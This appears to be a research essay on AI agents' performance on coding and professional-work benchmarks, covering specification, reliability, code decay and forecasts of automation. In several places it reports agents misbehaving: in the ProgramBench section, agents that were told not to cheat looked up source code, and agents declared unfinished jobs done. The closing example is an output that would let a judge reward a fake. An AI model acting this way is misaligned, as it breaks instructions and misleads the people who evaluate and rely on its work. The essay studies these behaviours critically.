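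The gap between the two dates should depend on what happens after the automated coder arrives. A gap of 20 years makes little sense if the coder quickly leads to AI that can do all AI research, and that AI quickly learns everything else. It is quite plausible if research has to wait for experiments, computing power and experience of real jobs. The panel's answers don't show which of these scenarios its members had in mind.

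People answering the question are also predicting a panel's future vote, which isn't quite the same as predicting when AGI will exist, because panel members might disagree about whether a system qualifies for years after it appears. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report on an earlier wave after critics found an error in how it presented a question of this kind.

People who forecast earlier dates can reply that the panel is moving in their direction. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of how much AI will affect society by 2040. Both groups also answered half a year before Patel changed his mind and METR published its study of Anthropic. If their answers hardly change in the next round, that would suggest that they had already allowed for this kind of progress, or that they don't think it matters much for other occupations.

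Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated Kokotajlo in November 2026, expects slower progress, taking the recent evidence into account. His median forecast for full automation is 2040. Yet he sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion (a rapid burst of AI improving AI) will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that both men said the difference between those probabilities was not huge and that society needs a plan either way.

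## Whether success on fully specified programs carries over to other software

People who expect early dates and people who expect late ones can agree that agents now finish some very large projects when the result is easy to check. They disagree about what this means for other software. Agents may fail elsewhere mainly because nobody has told them exactly what to build, which clearer instructions would fix. But working out what to build may be a separate, harder skill. If so, success on fully specified programs is a poor guide to how agents will do on most programming jobs.

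A specification can be a document, a set of tests or a working copy of the program. In 2026, people tried agents on projects with very different amounts of specification, from the whole source code of an existing program to a proposal that leaves most technical decisions open.

### Rebuilding a program without seeing its code

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, developed the MirrorCode benchmark with METR. The agent has to write a new program that behaves exactly like an existing one. It can run the original and read the documentation and some example tests, but it can't read the source code or use the internet. The 25 original programs include Unix utilities, language interpreters and tools for bioinformatics, cryptography and compression. All of them take typed commands and print text, which a computer can compare character by character.

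If the agent doesn't know what the original does with an empty file, it can run the original on one. It can also check its own version against the example tests as often as it likes. On average, 34% of a program's tests are hidden from the agent. Otherwise, an agent could pass by storing the right answer to every test in a table. A task counts as solved only if the new program passes every test, including the hidden ones.

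The main example in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* is gotree, a toolkit for analysing evolutionary trees, with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. At the $150 an hour that METR assumes for skilled work, the engineer would cost between $12,000 and $102,000. The task is 7 to 57 times as long as the 12-hour horizon METR measured for the previous model, Opus 4.6. Greenblatt had guessed about the same gap for easily checked work.

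Opus 4.7 did not solve gotree under MirrorCode's own rule, although the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported the task as solved. Its best versions of the program passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed on an unusual case in a command that edits dates. Epoch calls this near-perfect, which is a fair judgment of what the agent can do.

Opus 4.7 led the benchmark at launch with 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The 19-day attempt in the title cost $2,600 and ran without human intervention. Import AI quotes the researchers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could complete only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

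Epoch also runs a regularly updated leaderboard, but its scores aren't comparable with those in the MirrorCode paper. The leaderboard leaves out the ten smallest programs, which makes it harder. It is also easier in one way, because it allows 10 billion tokens per attempt, while the paper allowed 1 billion on all but the largest programs. Epoch stops each leaderboard attempt after seven days, so the 19-day run would not have finished.

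### Why the same model scored zero on a similar test

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, May 2026) set agents almost the same job. The agent again gets a program it can run and the documentation, and has to rebuild the program without internet access. None of the nine models tested fully rebuilt any of the 200 programs. The best model, Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. The same model scored 56% on MirrorCode.

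Size can't explain why the agents failed on every program in ProgramBench. The benchmark includes some enormous programs, such as the video tool FFmpeg and the interpreter for the PHP language, but the median program has 8,635 lines, about half as many as gotree, and the smallest has only 212.

The pass rule doesn't explain it either, though the rule is very strict. The median program has 770 tests, so a copy with an independent 99.5% chance of passing each one would have about a 2% chance of passing them all. The true chance would be higher, because one missing feature can cause many tests to fail at once. MirrorCode uses the same rule, though, with up to thousands of tests per program.

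Spending looks like a better explanation, since Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 per program on ProgramBench and $251 on gotree. But the agents on ProgramBench could have spent much more. In 98% of attempts, they submitted their work before reaching either the six-hour or the 1,000-step limit. GPT-5.4 typically ran only 17 commands and wrote nearly all of its code in one go.

The most likely reason the agents stopped so early is that they had no sign their programs were unfinished. On MirrorCode, the agent can run a command that grades its program on the example tests, and a low score shows that the program isn't finished. Yang, Lieret and colleagues never show the agent any tests, so it has to make up its own by running the original and the copy on the same inputs and comparing the results. It has everything it needs for this, since the researchers checked their tests and found none that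 used an option missing from the documentation. But the agents didn't make enough of these comparisons. Greenblatt's agents also tended to declare a job finished too soon.

The two benchmarks differ in other ways, including the harness, so this explanation isn't certain. If it is right, an agent like Opus 4.7 needs both a complete specification and someone to turn that specification into tests, as the browser makers did with the Web Platform Tests.

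Newer models have made some progress on ProgramBench. GPT-5.5 was the first to pass all the tests for one of the programs, according to SuanNi's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark*. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to August 13, 2026* (2026) reports that by August, Claude Opus 5 had fully rebuilt nine programs, more than four times the previous best. That is only 4.5% of the benchmark, but the nine include FFmpeg and the database SQLite, and in May the researchers had described FFmpeg as out of reach.

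However, "fully rebuilt" is too strong for FFmpeg. The ProgramBench tests run only about 47% of its lines of code, so a copy could lack many features and still pass. The agent couldn't have skipped features because they were untested, since it has no information about what the tests cover, but it could have missed some by accident.

### A compiler and a port

Two much larger projects came from people at Anthropic. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher there, described the first in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026). Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns C code into machine code, in about two weeks. It has about 100,000 lines, cost just under $20,000, and can compile the Linux kernel for three types of processor.

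The agents had no internet access, but C has a published standard and compiler writers have large test suites for it. The agents could also get the right result for almost any program from GCC, a free compiler in development since the 1980s. Carlini left the coding to the agents, but he built the harness and spent most of his effort on the tests, because he found that Claude would solve the wrong problem if the tests were not nearly perfect.

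At one point all sixteen agents were stuck on compiling the Linux kernel. They kept finding the same bug, fixing it and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini changed the setup so that GCC compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler compiled the rest. The agents then ran into different bugs and could work separately. Carlini made this important technical decision himself, so his agents were less autonomous than Rašić's was with SWB.

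The compiler is impressive but could not replace GCC. It needed GCC for a small part of Linux's start-up code on ordinary PCs, and its machine code was slower than what GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off. Tests that check only whether a program gives the right output can't reveal slowness. ProgramBench has the same limitation, as its paper acknowledges.

The second project was a port, which means rewriting a program in another language. Jarred Sumner created Bun, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. In July 2026 he described how agents had translated Bun's 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust in 11 days. That is about 21 times as much code as Kling's agents translated for Ladybird in two weeks.

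A port gives the agent more information than any other project here. The old code settles what the program does in every situation, and it also contains the design, including how people divided the program into parts and what data each part keeps. Most of the human work on the new Bun had gone into the old one over several years, however much steering the agents needed during those 11 days. The port is strong evidence that agents can translate code on a huge scale, but we can infer little from it about how long they would take to design something like Bun.

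### Starting from a requirements document

Programmers usually start with a description of what someone wants, but earlier benchmarks of this kind also gave the agent much of the design. *Repo0* (2026) points out that Commit0 supplies the files and function definitions and leaves the agent to fill in the missing code, while NL2Repo-Bench includes the correct architecture in its instructions.

In *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the agent designs the program itself. It starts with a requirements document, a list of the names and commands the program must offer, and an empty folder. It has two hours and no original program to run, and it cannot see the tests that decide whether it passes. The October release has 17 tasks, including a command-line toolkit, a client for storing large files, and a navigation filter, which estimates position from sensor readings.

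GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of the 17 tasks in OpenAI's Codex harness, for about $81 in total, but only 12 in OpenCode, an open-source harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14 in OpenCode but only 11 in Claude Code. The harness may therefore matter a good deal, though some of the difference is probably luck, because each setup had only one counted attempt per task. Astra came close on the two tasks it failed in Codex, passing 505 of 507 tests on one and 308 of 320 on the other.

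These scores are evidence against the idea that agents need a working original or a set of visible tests, but the requirements documents are unusually good. The researchers had language models write them from the code, documentation and tests of existing programs. Each requirement covers normal use, extreme cases and errors. One requirement, for a program that reads configuration files, is that users can supply their own way of converting decimal numbers without changing how the program reads whole numbers. Few customers would think to ask for that before seeing a program get it wrong. The documents give the agent what the original developers had already learned about users' needs.

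### Starting from a design proposal

*LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses documents that people wrote before the software existed. Developers of large open-source projects such as Python and Kubernetes discuss major changes in enhancement proposals, which explain a change's purpose and outline a design. One Python proposal, for example, was to replace the part of the language that reads programmers' code. Developers still had to work out how the new part should connect to everything else.

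The benchmark has 100 such changes to 29 systems. The average proposal is 5,000 words long, the average system has 2.4 million lines of code, and the developers who made the change added or deleted about 5,500 lines across 65 files. The agent gets the proposal and the system as it was before the change. To succeed, it must pass hidden tests of the new features without breaking tests that passed before.

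Peng and colleagues tried 28 combinations of model and harness. Opus 5 did best, completing 14% of the tasks in each of two harnesses, while the median combination completed 2%. Most failed attempts fell well short. Opus 5 in Claude Code passed only 53% of the tests of new features. On Zero2Repo, by contrast, most of the failed programs that reached grading passed at least 90% of their tests.

The researchers then also gave three of the agents a list of files and a description of the interfaces (the functions and classes that other code can use), both taken from the developers' own solution.

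| Agent | Proposal only | With files and interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 14% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 3% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode | 1% | 17% |

This is the most direct evidence on how much specification matters, because the tasks and the agents stayed the same. DeepSeek V4 Flash with the extra information did slightly better than Opus 5 without it, and cost about $1 per task compared with $15 for Opus 5.

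Some of the gain may come from the agent learning which names the tests use. The tests use the new features through their public interfaces, and the proposals mention few of the names the developers chose. If a proposal doesn't name a new function, an agent could choose a sensible name and fail because the tests use another. The researchers wrote their tests to accept different internal designs, but the public names would still have to match. Telling the agent the names would then raise its score even if it had already understood what to build.

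The agents also had trouble finding the right places to change. On average, they edited between 37% and 65% of the existing files that the developers had edited, depending on the agent. A good solution need not change the same files, but when the researchers analyzed the failures, the largest group of errors came from agents that had found only some of the relevant parts of the system.

Even with the extra help, Opus 5 failed two-thirds of the tasks, so better instructions would remove only part of the difficulty. The rest comes from making a large change to a large program that other people wrote. SWB's agent didn't have to do this because it wrote the whole browser itself. Ladybird's agents worked in other people's code, but they added small functions that already had tests.

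### Have the models already seen the answers?

Contamination could explain some of these successes. Nearly all the programs are open source, so their code was probably in the models' training data. An agent that has memorized SQLite's code is working from a much fuller specification than the documentation it was given.

Epoch screened the MirrorCode programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on others that did. Epoch concludes that memorisation is not the main cause of success but may still help. It expects the results to hold for unfamiliar programs.

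Another approach is to make the agent use a different programming language from the original. In ProgramBench's test of this, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did noticeably worse, three GPT models did slightly better, and the rest hardly changed. *RepoZero* (2026) bases a whole benchmark on this approach, with agents rebuilding C programs in Rust and Python programs in JavaScript, and reports success rates of about 40% for the best models. But changing the language is weak protection against memorization. The Bun port shows how well agents translate code they can read, and they may also be able to translate code they remember.

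Zero2Repo deliberately takes its first 11 tasks from well-known projects that the models had very likely seen in training, which allows a rough comparison with its six tasks from less famous projects. Across all 18 combinations of model and harness, agents succeeded in 100 of 198 attempts (51%) on the famous tasks and 34 of 108 (31%) on the others. Leaving out the navigation filter, which no agent solved, raises the second figure to 38%. One would expect a gap like this if remembering a program from training helps, but six tasks are very few, and they may simply be harder. Astra in Codex solved 10 of the 11 famous tasks and 5 of the other 6, so memory can't be the only reason for its success.

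LoLBench suggests that models often fail even when they have seen the answer. Its tasks come from changes that developers had already made to public projects, so the models had probably seen at least some of the solutions, but they still failed most of the time.

A more practical problem is that agents can look up the answer. ProgramBench tried four models with internet access and instructions not to cheat, and its automated judges flagged cheating on 20% to 36% of the tasks for three of them. In most of these cases the agent had looked up the source code. The judges often disagreed, so the true rate is uncertain. Rašić can't tell whether his agent obeyed his rule against copying, so an outsider would want to check the code before treating SWB as evidence of design ability.

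### How much the agent had to work out for itself

The table puts the cases roughly in order, starting with those where the agent had the most information about what to build.

| Case | What the agent had | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Bun port | All of the source code | 535,496 lines in 11 days |
| MirrorCode | Program to run, documentation, two-thirds of the tests | 56% at launch (Opus 4.7) |
| C compiler | Public standard, test suites, GCC to compare with | Compiles Linux, with a little help from GCC |
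| ProgramBench | Program to run, documentation | 0% in May (Opus 4.7), 4.5% in August (Opus 5) |
| Zero2Repo | Detailed requirements, names and commands | 88% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| LoLBench with extra information | Proposal, existing system, files and interfaces | 34% (Opus 5) |
| LoLBench | Proposal, existing system | 14% (Opus 5) |

Zero2Repo doesn't fit the steady fall in scores from top to bottom that would appear if only the amount of specification mattered. Its agents were newer than those on ProgramBench and most of its programs are fairly small, which explains part of the difference. The form of the specification probably matters too. An agent can find out anything about a working program by running it, but it has to think of the right things to try, which a good requirements document lists.

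The drop from Zero2Repo to LoLBench appears even when the same model takes both tests, so newer models alone don't explain it. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved 5 of 17 tasks (29%) on Zero2Repo and 3 of 100 on LoLBench, using the OpenCode harness for both. On LoLBench, the agent has to interpret a vaguer document and also fit its work into millions of lines of existing code. Only the trial with added files and interfaces separates these two difficulties, and it suggests that both are large.

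Success on programs that an agent can copy carries over to new programs of modest size, provided that someone has described them very carefully. This supports Greenblatt's view that agents can already do a lot of software work. It also goes a little beyond the projects he had in mind, because the Zero2Repo agents had to write their own tests. Success carries over much less well to major changes in large existing systems, which make up a large part of professional programming, and there the evidence currently favours the sceptics. But LoLBench is only a few months old, and its published results don't include Astra or Opus 5.5. Results can also change quickly, as when ProgramBench went from no solved programs to nine in about three months.

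A browser belongs near the top of the table because it has public standards and tests. Building one would therefore add little to the evidence we already have from MirrorCode and the C compiler about less specified software.

The hospital ward's scheduling program would come below LoLBench, because it has no written requirements. The agent would have to ask the head nurse questions, show her drafts and notice what she had forgotten to mention. The benchmarks in the table give the agent no one to ask. Yang, Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark that tries to provide someone, SWE-Together, which rebuilds 109 tasks from recorded sessions between users and agents. A language model plays the user and passes on the feedback. They point out that whether the agent can succeed then depends on how well that model conveys what the real user wanted.

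## Whether the work is reliable and the code can be maintained

Most benchmarks check only whether a program passes its tests. For people to use the program for years, it must also handle situations nobody tested, programmers must be willing to take responsibility for the code, and changes must not break what already works. An agent's code can meet one of these requirements and fail the others.

### Does it work every time?

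Time horizons and Karpathy's march of nines are both about how often an agent finishes a task. A finished program can also be unreliable if it works in ordinary use but fails on anything unusual.

In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents repeatedly extend their own programs. The benchmark has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. The agent starts with an empty folder and a description of what the program should do first. At each later checkpoint, it gets a new description and the files it left behind, but not its earlier conversation. The descriptions specify only the program's inputs and outputs, so the agent has to choose the design. It never sees the tests or its score.

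In one problem, the program first searches Python files for a piece of text. It then has to handle JavaScript and C++, match code by its structure, correct what it finds, and finally support three more languages. An agent that designed its first version entirely around Python has to redo much of it.

A checkpoint counts toward the core solve rate if the program passes the tests for behaviour stated or shown in the description. The isolated rate also requires the program to handle errors and less obvious cases. The strict rate requires all of this and passing every test from earlier checkpoints. Snorkel AI's leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*, includes several newer models.

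| Model and effort setting | Core | Isolated | Strict | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 69% | 32% | 16% | $3.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 71% | 32% | 14% | $3.84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 74% | 30% | 14% | $0.99 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 72% | 28% | 13% | $7.91 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 67% | 28% | 15% | $1.51 |

On more than a third of the checkpoints, Astra's program did its main job but failed at least one test of less obvious behavior. A single failed test is enough to put a program in this group, so many of them may be nearly right.

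The drop from the isolated to the strict rate does not by itself show decay, because accumulated failures alone could produce a larger drop. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of passing the new tests at each checkpoint and never repairs a failure. It would meet the strict standard 30% of the time at the first checkpoint, 9% at the second and under 3% at the third. Over five or six checkpoints this averages about 8%, roughly half of what the leading models score. The models probably do better because some problems are much easier than others.

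Astra met the strict standard on 32 checkpoints and the older GPT-5.5 met it on 29, a small gain compared with those on ProgramBench. The gain may be small because the agents never find out which unusual cases they missed. SlopCodeBench is therefore better evidence about the parts of a browser that the Web Platform Tests don't cover, such as downloads and saved profiles.

Passing a test doesn't guarantee correct behaviour either. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites a check of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source Python projects. Of the AI-written fixes that counted as successful, 7.8% failed other tests written by the projects' developers. Another comparison found that 29.6% behaved differently from the human fix, although a difference isn't always an error.

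### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Maintainers of an open-source project usually review a proposed change before merging it into the main code. In August 2025, METR tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet could meet this standard on 18 real tasks from two large projects. The model's changes passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its changes and judged that every one needed more work before a maintainer could merge it.

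Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The researchers estimated that a person could fix such changes in 26 minutes on average. The original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on the tasks, so the agent's unfinished work had still saved time on these four.

For a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that pass the benchmark's tests. They rejected some for poor style and others because they broke existing code or didn't solve the problem.

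The agents had only one attempt and, unlike human programmers, couldn't respond to the reviewers' comments. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR thinks better instructions could prevent many of the rejections. But the changes were small (the human versions averaged about 17 lines), and METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

Gorinova and colleagues, who work for Tessl, a company that sells tools for coding agents, cite a study of 456,000 pull requests written by agents. Acceptance rates in live projects ranged from 35% to 64%. Maintainers also reject pull requests for reasons other than quality, such as not wanting the feature.

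In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to turn maintainers' judgement into a benchmark. They work for Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin and so has a commercial interest in how people compare agents. More than 20 maintainers helped to write 150 tasks and listed the faults that would make them refuse a change. A change with any of these faults scores zero.

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all of Cognition's tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. That implies about 87% on the easiest 50, so the very low headline figure depends heavily on which tasks Cognition counts. Cognition does not plan to publish the tasks, so the results are hard for outsiders to check.

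One published example shows what tests can miss. Opus 4.8 had to write a function for printing a program's warnings and use it everywhere. For warnings several lines long, it sent the first line through the new function and the rest directly to the error output. Users would see no difference, but if someone later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning would reach the file.

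### More code, but few more releases

If people have to check and finish what agents write, a speedup in coding should produce a smaller increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for this in data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They used Microsoft's records and traces in public projects to identify when developers began using AI tools. They compared each of these developers with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because a current developer with no visible AI use might be using it privately.

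The study covers autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. Together, these tools increased commits by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

The gap between the 180% rise in commits and the 30% rise in releases is somewhat exaggerated. The release figure excludes agents that work alone, because they can't publish a release. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%. The release figure also excludes most developers, because they had published nothing in the 11 weeks before they adopted a tool. The developers it includes may gain more or less from AI than the others. Still, adopters of Claude Code made 199% more commits and published only 29% more releases, so a large gap remains.

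Demirer and colleagues think human work is the bottleneck. They estimate that code and human effort have to go together in roughly fixed proportions, which means that writing far more code achieves little unless people also review, test and release more. Some of this work is technical, and people still do it because AI does it badly, as Demirer explains in Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

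Another possibility is that much of the extra software isn't worth using. New apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but their total number of ratings stayed roughly flat. The share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. These apps may be poor, or people may not have time to discover the good ones. The study doesn't measure quality directly, so it can't distinguish bad code from good code that is awaiting review.

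### Can someone change it later?

SlopCodeBench measures decay with two scores, erosion and verbosity. Erosion rises when an agent keeps adding to functions that are already complicated. Orlanski and colleagues first give each function *f* a mass:

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)}$$

*CC* is the number of independent paths through the function, which grows with every branch, and *SLOC* is the number of lines of code in it. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with more than ten paths.

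For example, a function with 20 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 200. Ten small functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each have a combined mass of 200, so erosion is 50%. If the agent puts its next feature into the big function, bringing it to 30 paths and 144 lines, erosion rises to 64%. If it writes three more small functions instead, erosion falls to 43%.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns.

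Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Over eight checkpoints, the main function in one of Opus 4.7's programs grew from 38 lines to 240, with a pair of nearly identical branches for each of seven options. Average erosion was 0.68, compared with 0.34 in 473 human Python projects, and average verbosity was 0.44, compared with 0.19. Erosion also rose over time in 53% of the human projects. Astra's verbosity on the leaderboard is 0.16, slightly below the human average, but its erosion is still 0.56.

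These scores show that the code gets messier, but not that the mess causes failures, because later checkpoints may simply be harder. To separate these effects, Pan (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, ran 1,996 maintenance tasks twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from code containing the agent's own earlier changes. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks on average when building on their own changes, and did worse in all ten combinations of model and coding system.

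*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) reports a similar tendency after only one earlier change, though the effect varied by model and type of task. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed merged changes in real projects for 90 days and found that, on several measures, five commercial agents differed more from one another than from human programmers.

### If agents do the maintenance

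Messy code may matter mainly because people find it hard to work with. Rašić has never read SWB's code, and if agents do all the future work on it, perhaps nobody will need to. METR raised this possibility in 2025 but thought it somewhat unlikely, because good tests, documentation and clear code seem useful to anyone as a project grows.

There is some evidence that coding agents can work with messy code. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi, 2026) compared pairs of projects that behaved the same but differed in how clean the code was. In 660 trials, Claude Code succeeded as often on the messy versions, although it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens on the clean ones. Trivedi works for SonarSource, which sells tools for checking code quality, so the company had little to gain from the result on success rates.

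Orlanski and colleagues also told three GPT models to avoid bloated code. This reduced erosion by between 34% and 58%, but the strict solve rate fell by an average of 2.4 points. This suggests that messy code is not the main obstacle at later checkpoints, though the extra instructions may have distracted the agents.

The losses that Pan measured are evidence against the idea, but he attributes them mainly to tests that the agents' earlier changes had left failing, and much less to code that was hard to change. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, standard measures of maintainability explained little, and the clearest warning sign was small, unintended changes in behaviour. Inherited bugs therefore seem to cause agents more trouble than poorly written code does. A project with thorough tests could reduce this problem by making agents fix every failure before they add anything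 new.

Trivedi gave both versions of each project the same architecture, so his trials don't test whether agents can cope with a bad design, the sort of flaw that Terzian found in FastRender. The experiments are also short. SlopCodeBench stops after at most eight checkpoints, by which time the average cost of a checkpoint has more than doubled, though the programs have also grown. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026), a plan for a large study, describes the long-term effect of coding agents on maintainability as largely unexplored.

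### A year of maintaining a browser

A longer experiment could put agents in charge of a working browser for a year, while standards change, websites are redesigned and outsiders report security holes. Each day, testers would open a fresh sample of websites that the agents hadn't chosen, and record crashes, broken pages and how long each fault lasted. They would also count the Web Platform Tests that used to pass and now fail, because a rising number of passes can hide these failures. They would have to keep some tests secret from the agents.

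Security specialists would attack each release and record how quickly the agents fixed the holes and whether similar ones came back. The organisers would also track user complaints and changes that the agents had to undo, two of the signals that Gorinova and colleagues consider closest to the truth. They would log any time a person spent reading code or choosing a design, because agents aren't maintaining a browser alone if it needs an expert every week.

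Maintainers from Ladybird or Servo could review a random sample of the agents' changes, mixed with human changes and with the authors' names removed. The human changes are needed as a baseline. METR's reviewers accepted only 68% of work that real projects had already merged, so a 60% acceptance rate for the agents might look poor without that comparison.

It is more difficult to measure whether the code is getting harder to change, because new models would probably arrive during the year and could make up for the decay. The organisers could set aside a few features at the start that the agents must not add. Every month, they would ask the same older model to add those features to a copy of the current code. If it succeeded less often or needed more tokens over time, the code would have become harder to change, even if the newest agents were still keeping up.

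## Whether progress in software extends to other professional work

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from software, which may be unusually easy to automate. A coding agent can run tests in seconds to find out whether a change worked, but no program can check whether a client will like an architect's floor plan. Sometimes the results of work also take months to appear. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) left search engine optimisation out of the freelance projects they collected for the *Remote Labor Index* because its results can't be judged immediately.

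Programmers have also put huge amounts of their work online, often with the tests and a record of every change, and AI companies train on it. Architects and animators publish far fewer of their working files. Mazeika and colleagues had to buy old projects from freelancers, for an average of $41 each.

Code is text, which language models handle well, and an agent can do all of a programmer's work by typing commands. Designers, by contrast, work by eye in programs like Photoshop. Early tests of agents on design work ran on Linux, where Photoshop isn't available, so the agents had to use weaker substitutes.

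Agents still fail most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, even though freelancers did all of them on computers. Progress in software therefore doesn't extend to other work just because that work is done on a computer.

### Three tests of whole tasks

The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects, mostly past jobs by freelancers on Upwork. One freelancer spent 60 hours on a 3D model and animations of earbuds, and another spent 30 hours arranging "Singing in the Rain." The median project took 11.5 hours, and the mean was 28.9 hours.

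The agent receives the client's brief and files. Human judges compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three people judge each project and the majority decides.

In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or 6 of the 240. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, as reported in Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder gives 16.1%.)

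Some of this rise comes from better working conditions. At first, agents had one hour and a budget of $30 per project. They now have up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticises the work as a demanding client would. But Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 8.3% under the new conditions, so those conditions can't explain why Fable 5 did twice as well. However, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50, because its tokens cost more.

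OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers more ordinary office work. Its tasks are based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. In one, an account manager has to prepare a price quote for medical equipment as a spreadsheet. The tasks take people about seven hours on average, and experts compare the AI's work with a professional's.

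*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro was winning 60% of these comparisons and tying another 14%. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, has no GDPval score.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests longer workflows in 55 fields, from finance to brain imaging. More than 250 experts helped build it, many by submitting projects that had taken them days or weeks. It includes only projects whose results can be graded by a clear rule. A request to design a role-playing game with monsters doesn't qualify, but a request to reproduce a particular existing game does, because a program can compare the two games' maps and characters.

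Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest pass rate, 45.9%, on Snorkel AI's November leaderboard for *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 follow at 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra has 42.6%. Gemini passed 56 of the 122 tasks and Astra passed 52, a gap of only four tasks, so the order could easily be luck. OpenAI's table gives Astra 59.3%, which is between Astra's pass rate and partial-credit score on Snorkel AI's leaderboard. The two sources probably use different versions of the test or different scoring rules.

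### Why the scores differ so much

Task length alone doesn't explain the differences in scores. Projects in the Remote Labor Index take people about four times as long as those in GDPval, but the shortest tasks are in APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor. Its tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and take experts about two hours. The best model scored 30% on it in February 2026, less than half the best score on GDPval. Agents have to find the relevant files among many from unrelated projects, and Mercor deliberately made the tasks harder for AI.

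| Test | Average human time | Who judges | What counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | An AI with a list of required facts | Meeting the list | 30% (February 2026) |
| GDPval | 7 hours | Human experts | A win or tie against a professional | 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | Trained human judges | At least as good as the freelancer | 15.8% (July 2026) |
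| Agents' Last Exam | Often days or weeks | A program | Passing in full | 45.9% (November 2026) |

Length doesn't predict success within the Remote Labor Index either. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did about as well on the longest projects as on the shortest, or slightly better. Current models can finish some coding or digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't do some jobs that a person can do quickly, such as transcribing music. METR's time horizon relies on longer tasks being harder, so it fits these projects poorly. Extending METR's chart therefore won't show when agents will be able to do them.

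The kind of output probably matters more. Most GDPval tasks require documents and spreadsheets, while most Remote Labor Index projects require things like videos and 3D models. When Scale Labs examined failed projects from the first agents it tested, 46% looked amateurish, 36% were incomplete and 18% had technical faults such as corrupt files. Some had several of these problems.

The choice of judge can also more than double a score. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened and inspected the files as a client would, and adjusted it until it matched the overall human score for older models. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human judges, and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%.

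One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced a good one with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures. To catch the mismatch, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look around, which AI agents still do badly. This is a problem for training as well as testing, because a company that used an AI judge to reward its AI models would sometimes reward fakes.

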